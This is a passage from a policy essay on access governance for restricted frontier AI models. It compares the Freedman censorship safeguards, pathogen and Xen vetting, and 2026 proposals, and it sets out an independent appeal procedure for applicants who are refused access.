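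A licensing law based on *Freedman* might require a developer to notify an agency before publishing a model's weights, and then to wait, say, 30 days. To stop publication, the agency would have to go to court within that time and present evidence of the danger; otherwise the developer could publish. If the agency did go to court, the weights would stay private until a judge ruled, on a short deadline. Classified evidence would make this harder, though a judge can examine it in private.

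The burden of proof is the most doubtful part of applying *Freedman* to AI. The rule that the censor must justify the restraint suits hosted access, which a gatekeeper can end at any time, but it suits open weights less well because nobody can take them back after release. Even for open weights, the government should have to act quickly and answer to a court.

The June directive against Anthropic would have failed all three tests. It took effect within ninety minutes, lasted 18 days without a court ruling on it, and left the company to argue that its product was safe. Preserving the existing situation would mean delaying the release of an unreleased model, but Fable 5 had already been public for three days, so the rule would have kept it available until a judge decided. Officials who feared an imminent attack could hardly have accepted that. An emergency exception with a hearing a few days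 later would be better.

*Freedman* also applies to fewer decisions than its principles suggest. It binds only governments, so it gives no rights to a security firm that Anthropic refuses. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court declined to require all the *Freedman* safeguards for park permits that did not depend on what people wanted to say. A government could argue that it licenses a model because of its abilities, not any message, and a court might agree. The Constitution would then not require the safeguards, and legislators would have to adopt them on grounds of fairness.

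### What carries over to AI models

| Arrangement | Who decides | Authority | Published criteria | Appeal | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens | Two federal agencies, after an FBI check | Statute | Yes | Yes, but none of four succeeded in 2024 | 18 people barred in 2024; some laboratories waited years |
| Bird flu papers | Journal editors, advised by a board | None for selecting readers | None | None | No selective access; full publication |
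| Xen's early warnings | The project's security team | Rules adopted by the project's community | Yes, in detail | Through the project's governance | 27 organisations added in six days in 2014 |
| Platform data | The regulator where the platform is based | EU law | Yes | Courts | Nearly seven months before the first data requests began |
| Film licences after *Freedman* | Censors, subject to a court | State law, limited by the Constitution | Legal definition of obscenity | Prompt court decision | Licensing continued in Maryland until 1981 |

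None of the working arrangements ranks its applicants. The Seattle dialysis committee had to compare patients because it had too few machines, but a film licence or a warning about a flaw can go to everyone who qualifies. A gatekeeper can therefore learn much from these fields about deciding who is safe enough, but very little about choosing between a hospital and a bank when there is not enough computing power for both.

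Speed is the most obvious obstacle to copying them. If recipients of a new model have a lead of four to seven months over attackers, a review as slow as the Irish one would use up at least half of it. The Xen team was much faster because it asked for public evidence that it could check quickly. Anthropic similarly lets a testing firm qualify with a recent credit for finding a flaw. But an organisation on Xen's list only has to keep a secret for a couple of weeks, whereas a recipient of a powerful model can misuse it for as long as it has access. Quick checks of public evidence therefore suit defensive tiers, but not a tier that allows attacks on power grids.

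For the higher tiers, a gatekeeper can save time by vetting people before the next model exists. The FBI's assessment of a scientist lasts three years and can be used at several laboratories. A shared assessment for security testers could spare them a separate investigation by every AI company, and might have helped the researcher whom Anthropic accepted and OpenAI repeatedly refused. But a wrongly refused tester would lose access everywhere, so a shared assessment would need a better appeal than Anthropic or OpenAI offers now.

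The project-by-project control used for pathogen research does not carry over to general-purpose models. A laboratory registers particular agents, rooms and kinds of work, and needs permission to change them. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 amendments to registrations, 551 of which altered a work objective or its supporting documents. Reviewing each change is manageable for 230 organisations with slow experiments. But a security team may give a model dozens of different tasks in a day, so a reviewer can approve only broad purposes and must rely on monitoring to check individual tasks. Regulators would also need to define dangerous models by a capability threshold, because a list of names like the one used for pathogens would be out of date within months.

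Private ownership limits what a public reviewer could do for refused applicants. The pathogen programme can forbid a laboratory to keep anthrax, but it does not require anyone to supply anthrax. A law that copied the programme could not make Anthropic admit a safe recipient, only stop it from admitting a dangerous one. Article 40 goes further by requiring platforms to give their data to researchers whom a regulator approves. A similar law for AI would be more intrusive, because a developer would have to keep running an expensive model for a customer it did not choose. A milder version would let a regulator overturn a refusal only if the company had broken its own published criteria.

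Companies could adopt two of these practices without a new law. The first is Xen's division of labour, in which the people who decide applications cannot change the rules they apply. Anthropic's reviewers may also be unable to change their rules, but Anthropic can do so alone, whereas the Xen Project debates and votes on its rules in public. A company could give an outside body a say in changes to its criteria. The second is the pathogen programme's annual published count of approvals, refusals, reasons and appeals. The US government publishes these figures about access to anthrax, so AI companies and the White House can hardly argue that similar totals would help attackers.

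In the bird flu dispute, the government needed a way to select readers within weeks but had not created one in the five years since the need became apparent. The only options left were to publish everything or withhold it from people who could use it. With a hosted model, an unprepared government is more likely to let the developer choose recipients on its own, as happened in April 2026, or to shut everyone out, as happened in June.

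## Proposals for independent access review

Most of the plans for overseeing advanced AI that companies, researchers and members of Congress produced in 2026 focus on whether a model is safe to release. Few cover whether a particular hospital or security firm should be allowed to use it. Some of their methods would still work for access decisions, though the methods vary widely in how much power the gatekeeper would lose.

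### More disclosure by the same gatekeepers

A government could keep its power to choose recipients and explain how it uses that power. Two days after the White House said its framework for covered models was complete, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposed standards for judging it. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably review dual-use models before release. But De Mooy says a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out which models the framework covers, how long a review can last, who gets access and on what criteria, how a developer can contest a decision, and what the public will learn.

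Officials say their tests have to stay secret, and De Mooy responds with a precedent from export controls. For decades the US government has published simple thresholds, such as encryption key length, so that companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An AI developer could likewise use a public screen to check whether its model needs a review and, if so, officials would run the classified tests.

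The amount of computation used in training is the most convenient way to screen models, because a developer knows it in advance. An earlier US threshold was 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. But a developer can stay just below such a limit, and further training can make a model more dangerous with little extra computation. De Mooy therefore wants the threshold to determine only which models officials examine, and tests of dangerous capabilities to determine the rest. A similar division would suit applications for access, where a gatekeeper can publish what applicants have to prove without disclosing how it detects forged certificates.

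When a review's deadline passes, De Mooy would let the developer release its model unless the government names a legal power for holding it back and states its grounds. Every review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as approval with conditions or a limited delay, and the developer would get written reasons and could appeal to a different government authority. The government would publish yearly figures on the models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and their results. Officials who failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and if they kept failing, the question would go back to Congress. Without such a consequence, officials could ignore a duty to publish.

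De Mooy calls the list of approved organisations potentially the most consequential part of the process, but proposes no criteria for it. The proposal would give developers written reasons and an appeal, but would not give them to a water utility that officials left off the list. It would help the utility only if the government gave applicants the same rights.

### Outside checks on models and safeguards

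*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) covers access for outside evaluators, the companies and independent researchers who test models for dangers. Evaluators sometimes need to see more than a model's answers, such as its weights or training data, but giving them that access creates another way for the model to leak. Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, the paper lists seven risks, including theft of the model, stolen logins and access that lasts too long. It rates how serious each risk is for six kinds of access and matches the risks with protections, such as giving evaluators only what a test requires and ending their access on a set date. Google supported the work and itself decides which evaluators may examine its models.

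The paper excludes government regulators and does not cover recipients such as hospitals. Finding that a model is dangerous does not show whether Anthropic was right to refuse a particular security firm. But the protections are useful here, because anyone who reviews access decisions will have to handle secrets.

The most prominent commitment to outside checks is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from hacking and biological and chemical weapons. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an external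 auditor or evaluator should check them independently. A committee of independent board members should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the White House published some after a meeting with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

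| Date | What Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company can keep the December promise just by signing a contract. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might have helped to design the controls it is checking, or might accept a contract that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter standards, but the criticism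 is fair because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

Neither the four layers nor the deadlines cover who gets access to a model. An auditor might examine this indirectly, since a company's controls against hacking could include its checks on people who apply for looser safeguards. The auditor might then check whether the company had admitted someone it should have refused. But the accord gives the auditor no reason to look for wrongful refusals, and a company that turned away every small firm would easily pass such an audit. The companies could fix this at little expense by asking their new auditors to also examine a sample of refused applications.

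### Decisions by an outside body

When it announced Project Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that "an independent, third-party body" of companies and public organisations might be the ideal home for continued work on large cybersecurity projects. This suggestion is about the work of securing software. It does not cover access decisions, so it is not an offer by Anthropic to stop choosing recipients.

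Under a more ambitious arrangement, an outside body rather than developers would write the criteria for access to the most capable models, and a regulator appointed by elected officials would enforce them. Public AI security institutes would have a right to test these models and could refer a dangerous one to the regulator, which could keep it from the public until adequate defences were in place.

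This plan would do more than the others to address the complaint that company staff settle questions of value for people who cannot replace them. But one country's regulator is not accountable to hospitals in another. Waiting for defences to catch up is also a weak end date, because maintainers have fixed only about one in eight of the flaws they know of.

OpenAI also wants a stronger public institution, but would give it less power. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, not companies acting alone. It proposes that Congress make CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, permanent and eventually require it to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could release the model without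 penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. CAISI would also certify private assessors, and large developers would hire an independent auditor every year.

The plan sets no rule for choosing who receives a restricted model. It would serve OpenAI's interests, because developers would keep the final decision on release and a single federal law would replace state laws on the same risks. OpenAI does accept penalties for companies that break their safety obligations.

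Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's plan clause by clause for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. Khan points out that the evaluation would bind developers only if CAISI has enough staff to finish it on time. The certified assessors do not exist yet, and with only about five leading developers, government staff might do the job faster and more independently. The yearly audit would test whether a company followed its own safety framework, but not whether its public report left out something important. Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator, and that somebody settle disputes about what they may redact.

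*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) comes closest to addressing who may use a model. It proposes three tiers. Anyone could use systems meant for learning, even anonymously. Systems for research and development would require more identification and monitoring as they became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems, and everything they did would be recorded. A system's tier would depend on four measures: its capability, how independently it acts, how dangerous its field is, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The system would go in the highest tier that any of these measures indicated, so a developer could not put a powerful system in the open tier by calling it educational.

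Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, recommend that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, certify each system's tier, because nobody verifies the tiers that developers can quickly assign, and legislators have authority but work slowly. An international standards body would publish the criteria and the conditions of access. Toh and Jain compare this body to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical standards that let computers communicate online.

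The plan would stop a company from deciding by itself how restricted a model should be. But it gives much more detail on how to classify models than on how to decide who gets access to them. If two vetted organisations both wanted a scarce model, someone would still have to choose between them.

### Bills in Congress and Anthropic's draft

An outside body would be harder to ignore if a statute required companies to cooperate with it. De Mooy mentions two bills, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act. The first would require transparency, independent audits and security tests from developers of the most advanced systems. The second would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. Both bills would give Congress more information about AI developers, but their main provisions do not concern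 applicants for access.

Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico obtained and published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. To block a model, the government would also have to persuade a judge in Washington, according to The News International's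 *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

The draft puts the burden of proof on the government, as the Supreme Court did with film censors. Under such a rule, officials issuing the June directive would have had to show a judge that a method of bypassing Fable 5's filters threatened a catastrophe. Anthropic, whose products the directive shut down, has an obvious interest in such a rule.

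Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and may make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft reflects the policy framework the company published in June. Khan describes that framework as letting the government block or reverse deployments that fail safety tests. A model could surely fail a test without posing an imminent risk to 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised changes after the criticism.

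As Politico described it, the draft would protect developers from the government. Existing recipients would also benefit if it prevented another sudden shutdown, but it would not help a firm that Anthropic itself denies access.

### A combined procedure

None of these plans would both give refused applicants reasons and let someone independent review the decision. Together they contain most of what such a procedure needs, and other fields supply the rest. The procedure proposed below is for the higher tiers of a company's programme, and it would also bind officials wherever the government helps choose recipients. Its time limits are suggestions.

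1. Criteria: The gatekeeper publishes what each tier requires, how it ranks applicants when it cannot supply them all, and every kind of ground on which it may refuse a qualified applicant. Its methods for detecting fraud stay secret. New criteria do not apply to applications it has already received.
2. Conflicts of interest: Reviewers step aside if they have a personal or financial interest in the applicant. If the company itself competes with the applicant, an outside panel automatically reviews any refusal, because everyone at the company has the same conflict.
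3. Deadline: The gatekeeper decides within two weeks. If it does not, the panel takes over the application.
4. Reasons: A refused applicant learns in writing which ground applied, what evidence was missing and what would change the result. When a company and the government decide together, the letter says which of them objected.
5. Appeal: A panel of three outsiders, at least one of whom has a security clearance, decides within a week. It can overturn a refusal that breaks or misapplies the published criteria, but it cannot write new ones.
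6. Statistics: Every three months the gatekeeper publishes the number of applications, approvals, refusals, withdrawals and appeals, with the grounds, the waiting times and the size of the applicants.
7. Emergencies: The gatekeeper can cut off a recipient at once. The recipient gets a hearing within three days, and access returns unless the panel confirms the decision. In the first weeks after an unexpected jump in capability, the gatekeeper can also admit recipients without the full process, but the panel reviews those choices within a month.
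8. Expiry: The restriction on a given level of capability ends after six months. The panel can extend it by three months at a time if the gatekeeper provides new evidence, such as a comparison with the best open-weight models.

De Mooy and OpenAI would both let a developer release its model when a government review misses its deadline. That rule would be unwise for individual applications, because an unvetted applicant could get a model that writes exploits just because a reviewer was ill. A missed deadline therefore sends the application to the panel. The expiry date, by contrast, favours openness, because the gatekeeper can ask for an extension beforehand.

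The panel's power over refusals is deliberately narrow, because the company has to pay to run its model for anyone the panel admits.

### The small firm applies again

The hypothetical four-employee testing firm has enough certified staff to apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but no accreditation that would make applying easier. Suppose the reviewer doubts that the firm's redacted test report is genuine and rejects the application.

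| Stage | Anthropic's present rules | Combined procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | The firm can read the requirements, but meeting them does not guarantee approval | The firm can also read every ground for refusing a qualified applicant |
| During the review | It gets Defense Access if it qualifies | The same |
| Decision | Anthropic aims for two weeks | Anthropic decides by day 14, or the panel takes over |
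| Refusal | Anthropic sends an email and does not promise reasons | Anthropic writes that it could not verify the report and would accept confirmation from the client |
| Next step | The firm waits seven days and applies to Anthropic again | The firm sends the confirmation or appeals on day 15 |
| Outside review | None | The panel decides by day 22 |
| Testing for clients | The firm applies separately after it gets in, which takes about another week | Anthropic considers this as part of the same application |

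The firm gains most from the change in the fourth row. Under the present rules it might guess that the certificates were the problem and spend money on better ones, when a single letter from a client would have been enough. If Anthropic meets its present targets, a successful firm waits about three weeks before it can use the model for clients. The combined procedure would shorten that wait to two weeks. A firm that had to appeal would start on day 22, about a day later than a firm that succeeds at the first attempt today.

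The firm could still lose. If it had a hidden owner, the panel should uphold the refusal, though the firm would at least know which documents to produce. The procedure also would not get the firm into OpenAI's Daybreak, which excludes security services that a firm sells to others, because the panel could only confirm that the rule applied. The statistics would include the number of firms OpenAI turned away on this ground, which might help someone argue for a different rule.

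### Delay and workload

If recipients have a lead of four to seven months over attackers, a 22-day process uses between a tenth and a fifth of it. This is a real drawback, but most applicants would not need to appeal, and many could use the defensive tier while they wait. The emergency route also lets a gatekeeper admit the makers of the most widely used software on the first day, when each repair is most valuable.

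The number of appeals is a bigger problem. If 2,000 organisations a year applied to the higher tiers, the gatekeeper refused a fifth of them, and half of those appealed, the panel would hear 200 cases a year, or about four a week, which is manageable. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need advanced tools eventually. With 200,000 applications a year and the same rates, there would be nearly 400 appeals a week. The full procedure therefore suits only the higher tiers. In the basic tier, a second employee could recheck disputed refusals while the panel examines a random sample, which should reveal a faulty automatic check even if nobody complains.

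### Applicants who game the criteria

Publishing criteria can help criminals prepare for them, a risk that Anthropic already takes. The combined procedure would additionally disclose only general grounds for refusal. The gatekeeper would not have to reveal what made it suspicious, because a panel member with a security clearance could read the full file.

Criteria are harder to game if they rely on records that other people made before the applicant had a reason to fake them, such as an old public credit for finding a flaw. Monitoring has to catch the impostors who still get through. A gatekeeper can also write criteria to suit the customers it prefers. The panel could not overturn such criteria, but the figures on the size of refused applicants might reveal the bias.

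### Whose side the reviewers are on

Khan warns that a public body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from those who understand the technology best, usually the companies it oversees. An access panel would face the same pressure, because most people who can judge whether a firm is competent to write exploits have worked for an AI company or a large security firm, or want to work for one.

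A panel's independence also depends on how it is funded. Anthropic's draft prohibits making an evaluator's payment depend on the results, which prevents the crudest kind of pressure, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. It would be better for all developers to pay into a common fund and for someone other than the developers to appoint the panel's members, each for a single fixed term. Desai recommends that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before they start and submit to independent checks of their work, and both rules would suit panel members. The government should not make all the appointments either, because it helps choose who receives access and its appointees would be judging its decisions.

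None of this guarantees that the panel will be independent. If it never overturns a refusal, outsiders will see that in the published figures, but they can't tell from them whether the refusals were justified or the panel was timid.

### Leaks from the panel

Every extra person who reads an application could reveal its contents, which may include a client's test report, details of an unrepaired flaw or the reason a gatekeeper suspects someone of fraud. But a panel that hears appeals against refusals mostly needs documents about the applicant and hardly ever needs access to the model itself. It therefore poses less risk than the evaluators Hurel and colleagues have in mind, some of whom need to examine a model's weights.

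To protect sensitive information, panel members could read a file in a secure room, see only the parts that bear on the dispute, and lose access once they have decided. Renewals of a restriction are more sensitive because the panel would have to see detailed results of tests on the model. Only members with security clearances should handle renewals.

### The burden on small applicants

A right to appeal helps those who have the staff to use it. A large bank's lawyers can write an appeal in an afternoon, while the four-person firm would have to stop testing to write one. Desai raises a similar worry about audits of developers, warning that expensive assessments could shut out smaller firms. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a new company reaches just as it is about to catch up with the leaders.

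The panel should charge nothing, accept appeals on a short form and decide from documents, without requiring applicants to have a lawyer. It should hear only applicants who were refused access or lost it. If companies could appeal against someone else's admission, a large security firm could use the process to delay smaller competitors. Even with these rules, large organisations will probably appeal more often and more skilfully, so the panel should publish how often applicants of each size win.

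### Who authorises the reviewers

A panel needs legal authority to overrule a company or a government agency. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) want the government to be able to restrict dangerous models, but conclude that US agencies would need new legislation from Congress before they could require approval for AI releases. American courts expect clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. An agency would presumably also need such authorization to overrule a company's choice of customers.

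Under a statute, agencies would have to follow rulemaking procedures that Mark and Scher worry may be too slow for AI. Khan argues that public comment and a duty to give reasons for each change also keep a regulator from gradually coming to favour the companies it regulates. Rules on matters such as appeals do not need to change each time a model improves. Congress could therefore reduce the conflict between speed and these safeguards by fixing the procedure in the statute, including deadlines, reasons, appeals and expiry, and leaving the technical criteria to an agency that can change them quickly and take comments afterwards.

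Companies could also begin independent review without Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI could promise in their application terms to accept a panel's decisions, much as businesses agree to let an arbitrator settle disputes. A firm that was refused access could then try to enforce the promise as a contract. The six signatories of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use those meetings to adopt a common procedure. To avoid antitrust problems, the panel should consider each company's decisions separately.

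A voluntary panel would have two serious weaknesses. A company could drop the panel the next time it revised its terms, perhaps after losing an important case, although a promise to keep it for several years would make that harder. The companies also cannot bind the government, so the panel could order Anthropic to reconsider its decision about the four-person firm, but it could not make the White House explain why it had removed a hospital from a list of trusted partners.
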